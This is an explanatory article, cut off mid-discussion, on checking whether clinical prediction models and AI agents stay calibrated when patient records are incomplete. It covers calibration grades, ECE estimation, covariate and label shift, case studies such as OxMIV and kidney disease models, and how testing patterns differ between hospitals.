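# Checking whether clinical AI is calibrated on the incomplete patient records it meets in use

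## What calibration means for a model that reads incomplete records

A clinical prediction model takes what a hospital or clinic has recorded about a patient and returns a probability, for instance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, or that someone who has just had a heart attack will die within 30 days. Some are regression equations with eight inputs, and others are neural networks with thousands. Clinicians use the probability to choose between a conservative and an extensive operation, or to decide who gets a drug, and patients sometimes use it to make plans. In doing so, they assume that if a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. The idea comes from weather forecasting and dates from around 1950.

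Patient records may lack information that a model uses. For example, a blood test may never have been done, or its result may be stored in another hospital's system. A model can be well calibrated for patients with complete records but not for those with incomplete ones, because of how calibration is defined.

### The definition and the population inside it

Write Y for the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not), X for the patient's record and p(X) for the risk that the model computes from it. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives out,

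P(Y = 1 | p(X) = p) = p.

Calibration describes a model's predictions across a group of patients. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a prediction for a single patient cannot match the outcome exactly unless it is 0 or 1, because the patient either has the outcome or does not. If a model gives ten patients a 70% risk and seven of them have the outcome, the predicted risk matches the group's outcome rate exactly.

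The P at the front of the formula is a probability over a particular population of patients. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), therefore call a model calibrated only "in a given population". Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients at a university hospital a 20% risk, and 200 of them have the disease. At a district hospital, the same symptoms and test results may more often come from something milder, so that only 120 of 1,000 patients with a 20% score have the disease. The same model is then calibrated at the university hospital but overestimates risk at the district hospital. A model's source distribution is the population of inputs and outcomes on which developers built or tested it, and its deployment distribution is the population it meets in use.

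### Four grades of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged the ways of checking calibration into four grades, each of which implies the weaker ones.

The loosest form of calibration is calibration-in-the-large, which requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall outcome rate. A common measure is the ratio of observed events to expected events, which are the sum of all the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor, but the predicted risks added up to only about 350. The ratio was 1.23, so ADNEX was underestimating risk in that population. A ratio of 1 would not have proved much, though, because a model that gives every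 patient the average rate also achieves it.

Weak calibration adds a check on spread. The analyst regresses the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, where the log-odds of p is log(p/(1−p)):

log-odds of P(Y = 1) = a + b × log-odds of p(X).

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if b = 0.5 and a = 0, the outcome occurs in 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% and in 25% of patients with a predicted risk of 10%. Overfitting, in which a model has learned the noise in its development data, typically produces this pattern. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk on average.

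A model can get the average level of risk right but the spread of its predictions wrong, or the reverse. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its observed-to-expected ratio looked excellent at 1.01, but its calibration slope was 0.72. A second model, for the recurrence of breast cancer, had an acceptable slope of 1.10 but a ratio of 1.27.

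Moderate calibration, the property in the formula above, means that the observed rate matches the predicted risk at every predicted risk. A calibration curve checks this by plotting a smooth line of observed rate against predicted risk, which should follow the diagonal. In the heart attack example, the curve stayed close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 15% and fell below it beyond 20%, where the model overestimated mortality. Ten equal-sized groups of patients would have hidden most of this, because nine of them lay below 20% and the last averaged about 40%. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggest using at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without to draw a curve. If the outcome affects 2% of patients, finding 200 who have it takes about 10,000 records.

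Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs. One simulation had four inputs with three levels each, giving 81 combinations. In a validation set of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one patient, so the observed rate was either 0 or 1. Even with 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, predicted risks did not match observed rates across the combinations; with 10 million patients in each set, they nearly did. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call strong calibration utopian and recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one, when false alarms are weighted by their harm. This holds only on average because a moderately calibrated model can still be wrong in opposite directions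 for two kinds of patient who receive the same score.

### Expected calibration error, and how far to trust it

Machine-learning papers usually compress the calibration curve into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

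where n_b is the number of patients in bin b and n the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Patients with the outcome | Observed rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 600 | 5% | 60 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 20% to 40% | 250 | 30% | 75 | 30% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Over 40% | 150 | 60% | 60 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.030 |
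| All | 1,000 | 19.5% | 195 | 19.5% | | ECE = 0.060 |

Calibration-in-the-large is perfect in this table, but the predictions are too extreme at both ends, so the model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones. The calibration slope is about 0.56 if all patients in a bin share the bin's average prediction. The ECE of 0.06 reflects the miscalibration but not its direction, because ECE discards the sign of each gap.

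Binning can also hide calibration error, because errors inside a bin cancel. If half the patients in the middle row had a true risk of 10% and the model gave them 35%, while the other half had a true risk of 50% and the model gave them 25%, both averages would be 30% and the row would show a gap of zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can only make the true calibration error look smaller. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, the paper reports an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

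Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 20% risk for each of ten patients in a bin, two events would give a gap of zero. But one, three or four events often occur by chance, and taking the absolute value counts each of these differences as error. The average gap is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 patients. Using more bins therefore reveals more real miscalibration but also adds noise, because each bin holds fewer patients. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this trade-off for clinical models as worst when the outcome is rare. The uncertainty can be large in practice. For one of the models in *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, which covers hospital patients with schizophrenia, the ECE was 0.068, with a 95% interval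 from 0.059 to 0.142.

Language models complicate the measurement further because they tend to state their confidence in a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge exam shifted by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because many answers had confidence values near a bin's edge.

No estimator removes the problem entirely. When a model's predictions vary continuously, hardly any two patients share a score, so the outcome rate at exactly 21.37% can only be estimated by assuming that it resembles the rate at nearby scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the limit for squared ECE. For any estimator and any sample size, there is some population on which the estimator's average is off by at least c(1−c)/2, where c is a risk in the interior of the range that the model can output.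 At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. The paper's own estimator sorts patients by predicted risk, multiplies each patient's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next patient's, and averages the products. It needs no bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared ECE. It can still underestimate it if miscalibration changes sharply from one score to the next, which seems unlikely for most clinical models. For a hospital checking a single model, a calibration curve with a confidence band is more useful than any of these numbers, because it shows where the errors are and in which direction.

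### Ranking patients correctly is a different property

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model that gives 100% to every patient who has the disease and 0% to everyone else has an AUROC of 1. If every prediction is halved, the AUROC is still 1, but all of the patients given a 50% risk have the disease. The same problem arises with a model that correctly predicts risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% for four groups of 100 patients. Halving its predictions leaves the AUROC at 0.81, because the order has not changed, but the model now predicts 75 events where 150 occur. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk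 above 15%, the second group, whose true risk is 20%, is no longer treated.

In a more extreme example from Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but steer even women at extreme risk of cancer away from advanced surgery. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a real comparison of two cardiovascular risk models, validated on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, so choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have led to overtreatment.

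A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Log-loss depends on both calibration and how well the model tells patients apart. It is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over patients, and lower values are better.

### A record is a set of values and a mask

In the formula, X stood for the patient's record. For an incomplete record, it helps to split X into the values present and a mask, M, that shows which are missing, with M_j = 1 if measurement j is missing and 0 if it is present. (Some papers use the reverse.) A patient in an emergency department might have an age of 71, a heart rate of 118, a systolic blood pressure of 96 and no result for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The mask is then (0, 0, 0, 1). Patients whose records lack the same measurement or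 set of measurements form a mask group.

The difference between moderate and strong calibration matters when patients are divided into mask groups. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a predicted risk of 20%, and half of them have a lactate result. If 30% of those with a result and 10% of those without have the outcome, the observed rate is 20% and the calibration curve looks perfect at that point, although the prediction is wrong for both halves. Checking every mask is impractical because 20 measurements allow more than a million. Plotting separate curves for patients with and without one important test is often feasible, and it fits the advice of Van Calster, Collins and colleagues to plot calibration by subgroup, including subgroups based on variables the model does not use.

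Most models also need missing values to be filled in (imputed) before they can compute a risk. Riley and colleagues observe that the developers of most existing models never specified how to fill them in, so a patient's calculated risk depends partly on the imputation method the hospital uses.

How much a blank matters depends on why it is there. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, and lactate can illustrate them all.

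- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** The chance of a blank has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory machine ruins one tube in fifty, whoever the blood came from.
- **Missing at random (MAR).** The chance of a blank depends only on data that are in the record. Nurses follow a rule and test lactate in everyone whose systolic pressure is below 100, and the pressure is always recorded. Among patients with the same pressure, those with and without a result have similar lactate levels.
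- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** The chance of a blank depends on something that is not in the record, possibly the missing value itself. A doctor orders lactate because a patient looks gray and clammy, and nobody writes that impression down. Untested patients then tend to have lower lactate than tested patients with identical charts.

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because under MAR the blanks can follow a strict rule. An analyst cannot tell MAR from MNAR using the recorded data alone, because doing so would require the missing values, so someone has to know how the ward works. The labels also apply to a test only in a particular place and period. Lactate may be MAR in a hospital that follows the nurses' rule and MNAR in another hospital nearby.

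A lactate result can be missing for several reasons. A clinician may have judged the patient well enough to go without the test, which is a mildly good sign. The test may have been unavailable because the clinic has no analyzer or nobody runs it at night, in which case the blank mostly reflects the clinic. The result may still be pending, which may be a bad sign because somebody was worried enough to order the test, and the same patient will have a different mask an hour later. Or an ambulance crew or another hospital may have measured lactate, but the result never reached the receiving system. Those patients may be sicker than average, since a smaller hospital had a reason to send them on. All four cases appear as M_j = 1. Statisticians call missingness informative when the mask predicts the outcome beyond what the recorded values already do.

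### Fixed scores and clinical agents

A fixed risk score always gives the same number for the same recorded values and the same gaps, and a missing lactate stays missing until a person obtains it. A clinical agent is an AI system that reads patient information and can also ask questions, order or recommend tests, or take other actions. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial acne prescriptions under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

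For calibration, the important difference is that an agent can change the mask. If it requests a lactate test and waits for the result, M_j changes from 1 to 0 before it makes a judgment. If it decides the test is unnecessary, M_j stays 1. The records it makes predictions from therefore depend partly on its own behavior, and an update that makes it ask fewer questions would change its deployment distribution even if the arriving patients stayed the same. An agent may also return a recommendation without a probability, in which case there is nothing to compare with the observed outcomes until someone prompts it for one.

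## How changes in patients and practice break calibration

The deployment distribution of a fixed risk score usually changes for reasons outside the model: a hospital admits different patients, a disease becomes more common, or doctors begin to treat or diagnose it differently. To see what each change does to calibration, it helps to split the joint distribution of records and outcomes into factors, which is possible in two ways:

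P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

X is a patient's record and Y is the outcome. In covariate shift, the frequency of each kind of record, P(X), changes, but the risk for patients with a given record, P(Y | X), stays the same. In label shift, the outcome rate, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of records among patients with the outcome and among those without it, P(X | Y), stays the same. P(Y | X) can also change for reasons other than the outcome rate, for instance when a new treatment lowers some patients' risk.

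### A different mix of patients

Calibration depends on the risk given the record, and covariate shift does not change that risk. If a model's prediction is right for every kind of record, its average error stays zero however common each kind becomes. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves this formally in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, on the condition that every kind of record met in deployment also occurs in the source data.

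Real models are not strongly calibrated, meaning they do not give the correct risk for every kind of record. For example, a model that predicts cardiovascular events from age and diabetes might give a 20% risk both to 60-year-olds with diabetes, whose true risk is 25%, and to 70-year-olds without it, whose true risk is 15%. In a general practice with equal numbers of each, 20% of them have an event, so the model looks calibrated. Only the patients with diabetes attend a diabetes clinic, so 25% of the patients with a 20% score there have an event. The model looks worse at the clinic even though no patient's risk has changed, because its errors for the two groups cancelled out in the general practice and only one of the groups attends the clinic.

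Something similar seems to have happened to two dementia models that Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Against reflexive recalibration*. Other researchers tested the models in an older cohort than the one used to develop them. The models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, and refitting the intercept did not correct this. The researchers who tested them attributed the errors to body mass index and cholesterol relating to dementia differently at different ages.

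Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. If a clinic has more smokers and the model ignores smoking, patients with the same recorded inputs have a higher risk there than at the source. The relationship between the model's inputs and risk has changed, although smoking is no more dangerous than before.

AUROC can change under covariate shift even when every predicted risk is correct, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank than patients whose risks differ widely. A fall in AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a prognostic model needs refitting.

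### A higher or lower outcome rate

Label shift does break calibration, even for a perfect model, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the rule is

odds(Y = 1 | X) = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)].

Label shift leaves the first bracket as it was, because patients with the disease still have the same symptoms and test results, and so do patients without it. Only the second bracket changes. Writing π_s for the outcome rate at the source and π_d for the rate in deployment,

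deployment odds = source odds × [π_d / (1 − π_d)] ÷ [π_s / (1 − π_s)].

If 62.5% of patients had the disease at the source and 23.7% have it in deployment, the prevalence odds fall from 1.667 to 0.311, so the correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.186.

| Prediction at the source | Odds | Odds × 0.186 | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.28 | 22% |
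| 90% | 9.00 | 1.68 | 63% |
| 99% | 99.00 | 18.45 | 95% |

Without the correction, the model would predict a 60% risk for patients whose risk was 22%. The correction hardly changes predictions close to 0% or 100%, because the evidence in those records outweighs the prevalence.

Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, here −1.68. Pure label shift therefore changes the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1. The AUROC also stays the same, because adding a constant to every patient's log-odds does not change their ranking.

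Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect in 30 medical image classification tasks. They calibrated neural networks on balanced data and tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, did not solve the problem, because dividing the scores cannot add the constant that each class needs. Adding a constant for each class, and weighting the fit by the expected class frequencies, kept the error close to zero, even when the estimates of those frequencies were slightly off. However, the team created the shift by drawing different numbers of images from each class, which kept P(X | Y) fixed, and in real hospitals P(X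 | Y) may change too.

The correction also requires the original score to be a meaningful probability, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. If the model was overconfident at the source, the corrected predictions will be overconfident too.

An analyst can instead estimate the constant from data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a version that takes a pilot group of patients with known outcomes and adjusts the constant until the average prediction equals the group's outcome rate. This adjustment always produces a match, whatever caused the miscalibration, so the match is not evidence of label shift.

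By contrast, a hospital can sometimes detect when the formula fails. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, tried eight methods on an invented credit-risk example in which the default rate rose from 1% to 5%. Label shift could not have produced the new population's distribution of scores, and the formula gave an average risk of 6%. The other seven methods gave averages at or very close to 5%, but they distributed the risk differently among borrowers, and the AUROCs implied by their predictions ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. The new outcome rate alone is therefore not enough to determine the new risks. A hospital that knows its outcome rate can apply the formula and check whether the corrected predictions average to that rate. If it has outcomes for individual patients, it can also check whether the AUROC has stayed the same. Failing either check by more than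 chance would explain rules out pure label shift, but passing both does not prove it.

Which shift to expect depends partly on whether the patient's characteristics cause the outcome or result from it. In prognosis, characteristics such as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack, so a new mix of patients changes P(X). In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a new mix changes P(Y). Van Amsterdam therefore expects prognostic models to keep their calibration but vary in AUROC when they move between clinics, and diagnostic models to do the reverse.

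A published review of cardiovascular models, covering 1,170 validations of 342 models, allowed a partial test of van Amsterdam's argument. The relative change in AUROC from the original study varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as van Amsterdam had predicted. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review did not report calibration, so the test did not cover the more important half of the argument. The division between diagnostic and prognostic models is also rough in practice. Many diagnostic models include age, which is a cause of disease rather than a sign of it, and reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

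### A different risk for the same record

Calibration can fail even if the mix of patients and the outcome rate stay the same. For example, if doctors start giving a drug that cuts risk by a third to everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, the calibration curve would follow the diagonal up to 20% and then drop below it. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 20% would have the outcome. Lowering the intercept to correct this would also lower the predictions for untreated patients, making them too low.

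Swaminathan and colleagues collected cases in which researchers had investigated why a model was miscalibrated. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study, probably because the units differed in which patients they admitted and how they sedated them. A prostate cancer model underestimated risk in later cohorts. By then doctors were taking 12 tissue samples in a biopsy instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumors, so they reported high-grade cancer more often.

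The prostate model also had a problem with one of its inputs, family history. The model came from a screening trial that had asked every participant about family history and counted even a distant relative diagnosed late in life. Doctors in ordinary practice tend to record family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. A "yes" in a clinic's records therefore indicates more risk than a "yes" in the trial. Raising the intercept to account for this would increase the predicted risk for all the men, including those with no family history.

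The same reasoning applies to missing values. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a change in which measurements hospitals record acts as both covariate shift and a change in how the covariates relate to risk.

### Kidney disease models on a second cohort

These changes often happen together. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) developed five models of chronic kidney disease: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. The public dataset covered 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade trained the models on 279 patients, used 60 to recalibrate them and tested them on the other 61. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates a model by fitting a rising step function from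 its scores to the observed outcomes, worked best for four of the five. Naive Bayes did best without recalibration.

All five models had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients. The best version of each model had an ECE of at most 0.022, and the random forest's was 0.000 after isotonic recalibration. Eniolade applied these versions to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom (23.7%) had kidney disease. The ECE rose to between 0.680 and 0.761, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to random ranking. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite, ankle swelling and several urine findings, were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled each with the median or most common value from the Indian training set.

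The paper names the difference in prevalence as the most direct cause of the calibration error. That seems unlikely. A change in prevalence alone (label shift) cannot change the AUROC, which collapsed here. It would also have had little effect on the calibration of the best models. A random forest that separates every patient and has an ECE of 0.000 must be giving risks of practically 0% or 100%. The odds correction leaves such predictions where they are, so the random forest would have stayed calibrated if only the prevalence had changed.

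Four of the five models were probably giving nearly all 97 Boston patients a risk close to 100%. A model that gave every patient a 100% risk would have an ECE of 0.763, because 76.3% of them did not have the disease, and these four came within about 0.01 of that. The reason is unclear. The absent inputs may have contributed, and so may the Indian dataset, which is easy enough that a model can learn sharp boundaries that do not hold elsewhere. The disease label also differed. In the Boston data it was an estimated kidney filtration rate below 60, calculated from the creatinine level during a first admission, and an acute illness can temporarily lower that rate. Creatinine was also one of the models' inputs, so near-random ranking is surprising even with seven other inputs absent.

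The study shows that a model with an excellent internal ECE can still be badly calibrated on other patients, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed or how such models would perform in a real clinic. The Boston patients come from a demonstration subset of the MIMIC-IV hospital database, released for testing software and teaching, so Eniolade presents the study as a stress test. The subset also has only 23 cases, far fewer than the 200 needed for a reliable calibration curve. The confidence intervals for ECE are up to 0.18 wide, though even their lower ends are above 0.59.

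### A violence-risk tool moves from Sweden to England

OxMIV, the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool, estimates the chance that a psychiatric patient will commit violence within 12 months. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, developed it on 58,771 Swedish patients with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder, about 1% of whom committed a violent offense within 12 months. Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, tested it on 1,145 people assessed by early-psychosis services in two English counties, 131 of whom (11%) were violent within a year.

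The ratio of expected to observed events was 0.18: OxMIV predicted about 24 violent patients, and 131 were observed. The calibration slope was 0.84, with an interval that included 1, and the intercept error was 2.00 (95% interval 1.80 to 2.19). With that intercept error, the original tool would show a risk of about 1.5% for someone whose real risk was 10%. Whiting and colleagues changed only the intercept. This was bound to bring the ratio to 1.00, because they fitted the new intercept to the same patients. Better evidence for the change is that also adjusting the slope brought no substantial improvement, and that the remaining errors were mostly at high predicted risks, above any likely threshold for action.

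Label shift alone would produce a slightly larger intercept error than the observed 2.00. The predicted error is the logarithm of the ratio of the two prevalence odds, which is about 2.5 for a change in outcome rate from 1% to 11%. Most of the gap between 2.5 and 2.00 comes from rounding the rates. The Swedish count was 830 patients, or 1.41%, and the English rate was 11.4%, which gives a predicted error of 2.20, just above the top of the interval around the observed error.

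Despite this near agreement, label shift does not fully explain the miscalibration. The AUROC was 0.89 when Fazel and colleagues validated the tool in other Swedish regions and 0.75 in England, a fall that label shift cannot produce. The English patients were also much younger, with an average age of 25 against 44. The studies defined the outcome differently too. The Swedish study used criminal convictions, while the English study used police records of a violent offense or health records of violence involving a weapon or an injury. Of the 131 violent patients in the English study, 33 appeared only in health records. A broader definition raises the recorded risk of nearly everyone, so, like label shift, it mainly changes the intercept. Whiting and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to both the definition and the prevalence, but the intercept cannot separate their effects. The repaired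 tool is usable in those services, but a predicted risk of 10% now covers a broader class of events than it did in the original tool.

### The case against automatic recalibration

The usual advice after a validation like this is to update the model. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, recommended considering an update whenever a validation finds poor calibration. Writing in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, adjusting a model without asking why it was wrong. They cite the Framingham heart disease model, which several teams recalibrated for particular populations, including Japanese American men, Indigenous Australians and a Chinese cohort, with little or no discussion of why its predicted risks were wrong. Giving each group its own intercept amounts to adding race to the model, and most researchers would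 want a causal reason to do that.

The paper's main argument is a thought experiment. Hospital A develops a model of cancer recurrence. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumors differently, so B recalibrates it on its own data. If B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated version will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If both grading styles are common, each hospital should use the version that matches its own pathologists. If B is about to adopt A's grading, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at B. The calibration plot would look the same in all three cases.

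For example, a model of seven-year cardiometabolic disease risk overestimated risk in an Australian cohort. Its development data ran from 1989 to 2005, and the Australian data from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood pressure drugs. The two studies also defined cardiovascular disease differently. If the definition caused the overestimate, lowering the model's intercept is a reasonable fix for anyone who prefers the Australian definition. But if the drugs caused it, the lower intercept makes predictions right on average for a population with that level of treatment and too low for a patient who takes none of these drugs. A doctor might then withhold a statin because of a low predicted risk that reflects other patients' statin use.

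Many hospitals lack the expertise and data to investigate the cause, as Swaminathan and colleagues concede, and patients receive wrong risk estimates in the meantime. With an error as large as OxMIV's, leaving the old intercept in place would be hard to defend. Van Amsterdam also thinks that a model which relies on the effects of a disease probably always needs recalibration in a new setting. But that advice is compatible with the objection because it rests on a cause, the change in prevalence. Recalibrating separately at every site is often impossible. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, but many of these units have fewer than five beds and would need many years to collect enough outcomes. Knowing that a model fails wherever pathologists grade in a certain way would help hospitals that have no validation data of their own.

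Updating a model is most dangerous when the model itself caused the change. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, consider a score for emergency admissions that counts a drug as a risk factor. Suppose 20% of patients on the drug would need admission if they stayed on it, and 10% if they stopped. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so only 10% need admission. The score now looks badly miscalibrated because it predicted 20%. An analyst who refits it, using records from before the doctors acted and outcomes from after, will get a model that gives patients on the drug a 10% risk. Doctors who trust the new model will then leave patients on the drug, and 20% will need admission.

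The original score lost its calibration because it prompted treatment that worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a related result: if a model that guides treatment is calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Repeatedly refitting the model does not necessarily solve the problem. Liley and colleagues show that when doctors respond strongly enough to the scores, the scores from successive models can end up alternating between two values. A high score prompts treatment that makes the next score low, and the low score then leads doctors to withhold that treatment.

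## How missing measurements break calibration

Two hospitals can admit the same kinds of patients and treat them the same way, but order different tests. A model moved from one hospital to the other is then given records with different measurements missing. This alone can make its predictions wrong, even if the share of missing values stays the same and the average predicted risk still matches the outcome rate.

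### Two risks for the same recorded values

When a record is incomplete, "the patient's risk" can mean two things. Here x stands for the recorded values and m for the patient's mask. The risk can be P(Y = 1 | x), the outcome rate among all patients with those values, whether or not their other values were measured. It can also be P(Y = 1 | x, M = m), the rate among patients who have both those values and the same missing measurements. For a 71-year-old with a heart rate of 118 and no lactate result, P(Y = 1 | x) covers every 71-year-old with that heart rate, while P(Y = 1 | x, M = m) covers only those without a lactate result.

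Bayes' rule connects them:

odds(Y = 1 | x, M = m) = odds(Y = 1 | x) × P(M = m | x, Y = 1) / P(M = m | x, Y = 0).

The ratio at the end compares how common the mask is among patients who have the outcome and among those who do not. If it equals 1, the two risks are the same and the mask adds no information about the outcome. This happens when values are MCAR or when testing follows a rule based only on measurements that every record contains. If doctors test the patients who worry them, for reasons they do not write down, the ratio usually differs from 1 and the missingness is informative. Missingness can also be MNAR without being informative in this sense. For example, a ward that skips lactate tests at night produces MNAR data if its records omit the time of arrival, but the missing result does not help predict the outcome if patients who arrive at night are no sicker than the others.

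P(Y = 1 | x) depends only on the patients, but P(Y = 1 | x, M = m) also depends on which patients doctors test, and that can differ between hospitals.

### The same patients at two hospitals

Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are severely ill and have a 40% risk of dying. The other 800 are mildly ill and have a 5% risk. The expected number of deaths is 80 + 40 = 120, or 12% of patients. Doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill but do not record it. They order a lactate test for 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Hospital B has identical patients but orders lactate for a random 26% of them.

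| | A, tested | A, untested | B, tested | B, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 180 | 20 | 52 | 148 |
| Mild patients | 80 | 720 | 208 | 592 |
| All patients | 260 | 740 | 260 | 740 |
| Expected deaths | 76 | 44 | 31.2 | 88.8 |
| Death rate | 29.2% | 5.9% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Prediction of a model built at A | 29.2% | 5.9% | 29.2% | 5.9% |

The model in the last row uses only whether a patient had the test, not the result. It is perfectly calibrated at Hospital A, where it in effect uses the doctor's order as a diagnostic test. Of the patients who die there, 63.3% had a lactate test, compared with 20.9% of those who survive, so an order multiplies the odds of death by 3.0. At Hospital B, an order carries no information about whether a patient will die, so that factor is 1.

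The failure at B is easy to overlook. Both hospitals lack lactate for 74% of patients, so a monitor that tracks the rate of missing values would find no change. The average prediction at B is 0.26 × 29.2% + 0.74 × 5.9% = 12.0%, which equals the death rate, so the model passes calibration-in-the-large. Its ECE, however, is

0.26 × |12.0% − 29.2%| + 0.74 × |12.0% − 5.9%| ≈ 9.0 percentage points.

The calibration slope at B is 0 because the outcome is unrelated to the prediction, and the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50. If doctors gave an intensive treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, 180 of the 200 severe patients at A would get it. At B, only 52 severe patients would get it, along with 208 mild patients who do not need it.

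A model that ignored the mask would give every patient the average risk, 12%. That prediction is calibrated at both hospitals, although at A it is too low for tested patients and too high for untested ones. Its log-loss is 0.367 at both hospitals. The model that uses the mask has a log-loss of 0.324 at A and 0.408 at B, so it does better at A and worse at B (lower is better).

Giving the model the lactate result would not solve the problem. Suppose 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones have high lactate, and lactate does not help predict death once severity is known. At A, 36.5% of patients with a high result die, compared with 22.5% at B. For a normal result, the rates are 17.6% and 7.1%. The rates are higher at A because tested patients there are more likely to be severely ill than tested patients at B with the same result. If a developer at A dropped the mask and trained only on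 tested patients, the model's predictions would still depend on A's ordering habits. Untested patients at A have a death rate of 5.9%, which is lower than the rate for patients whose lactate was normal.

### How much the decision to test reveals

In real records, which measurements are missing can be a strong predictor. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) cites a study in which, for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did.

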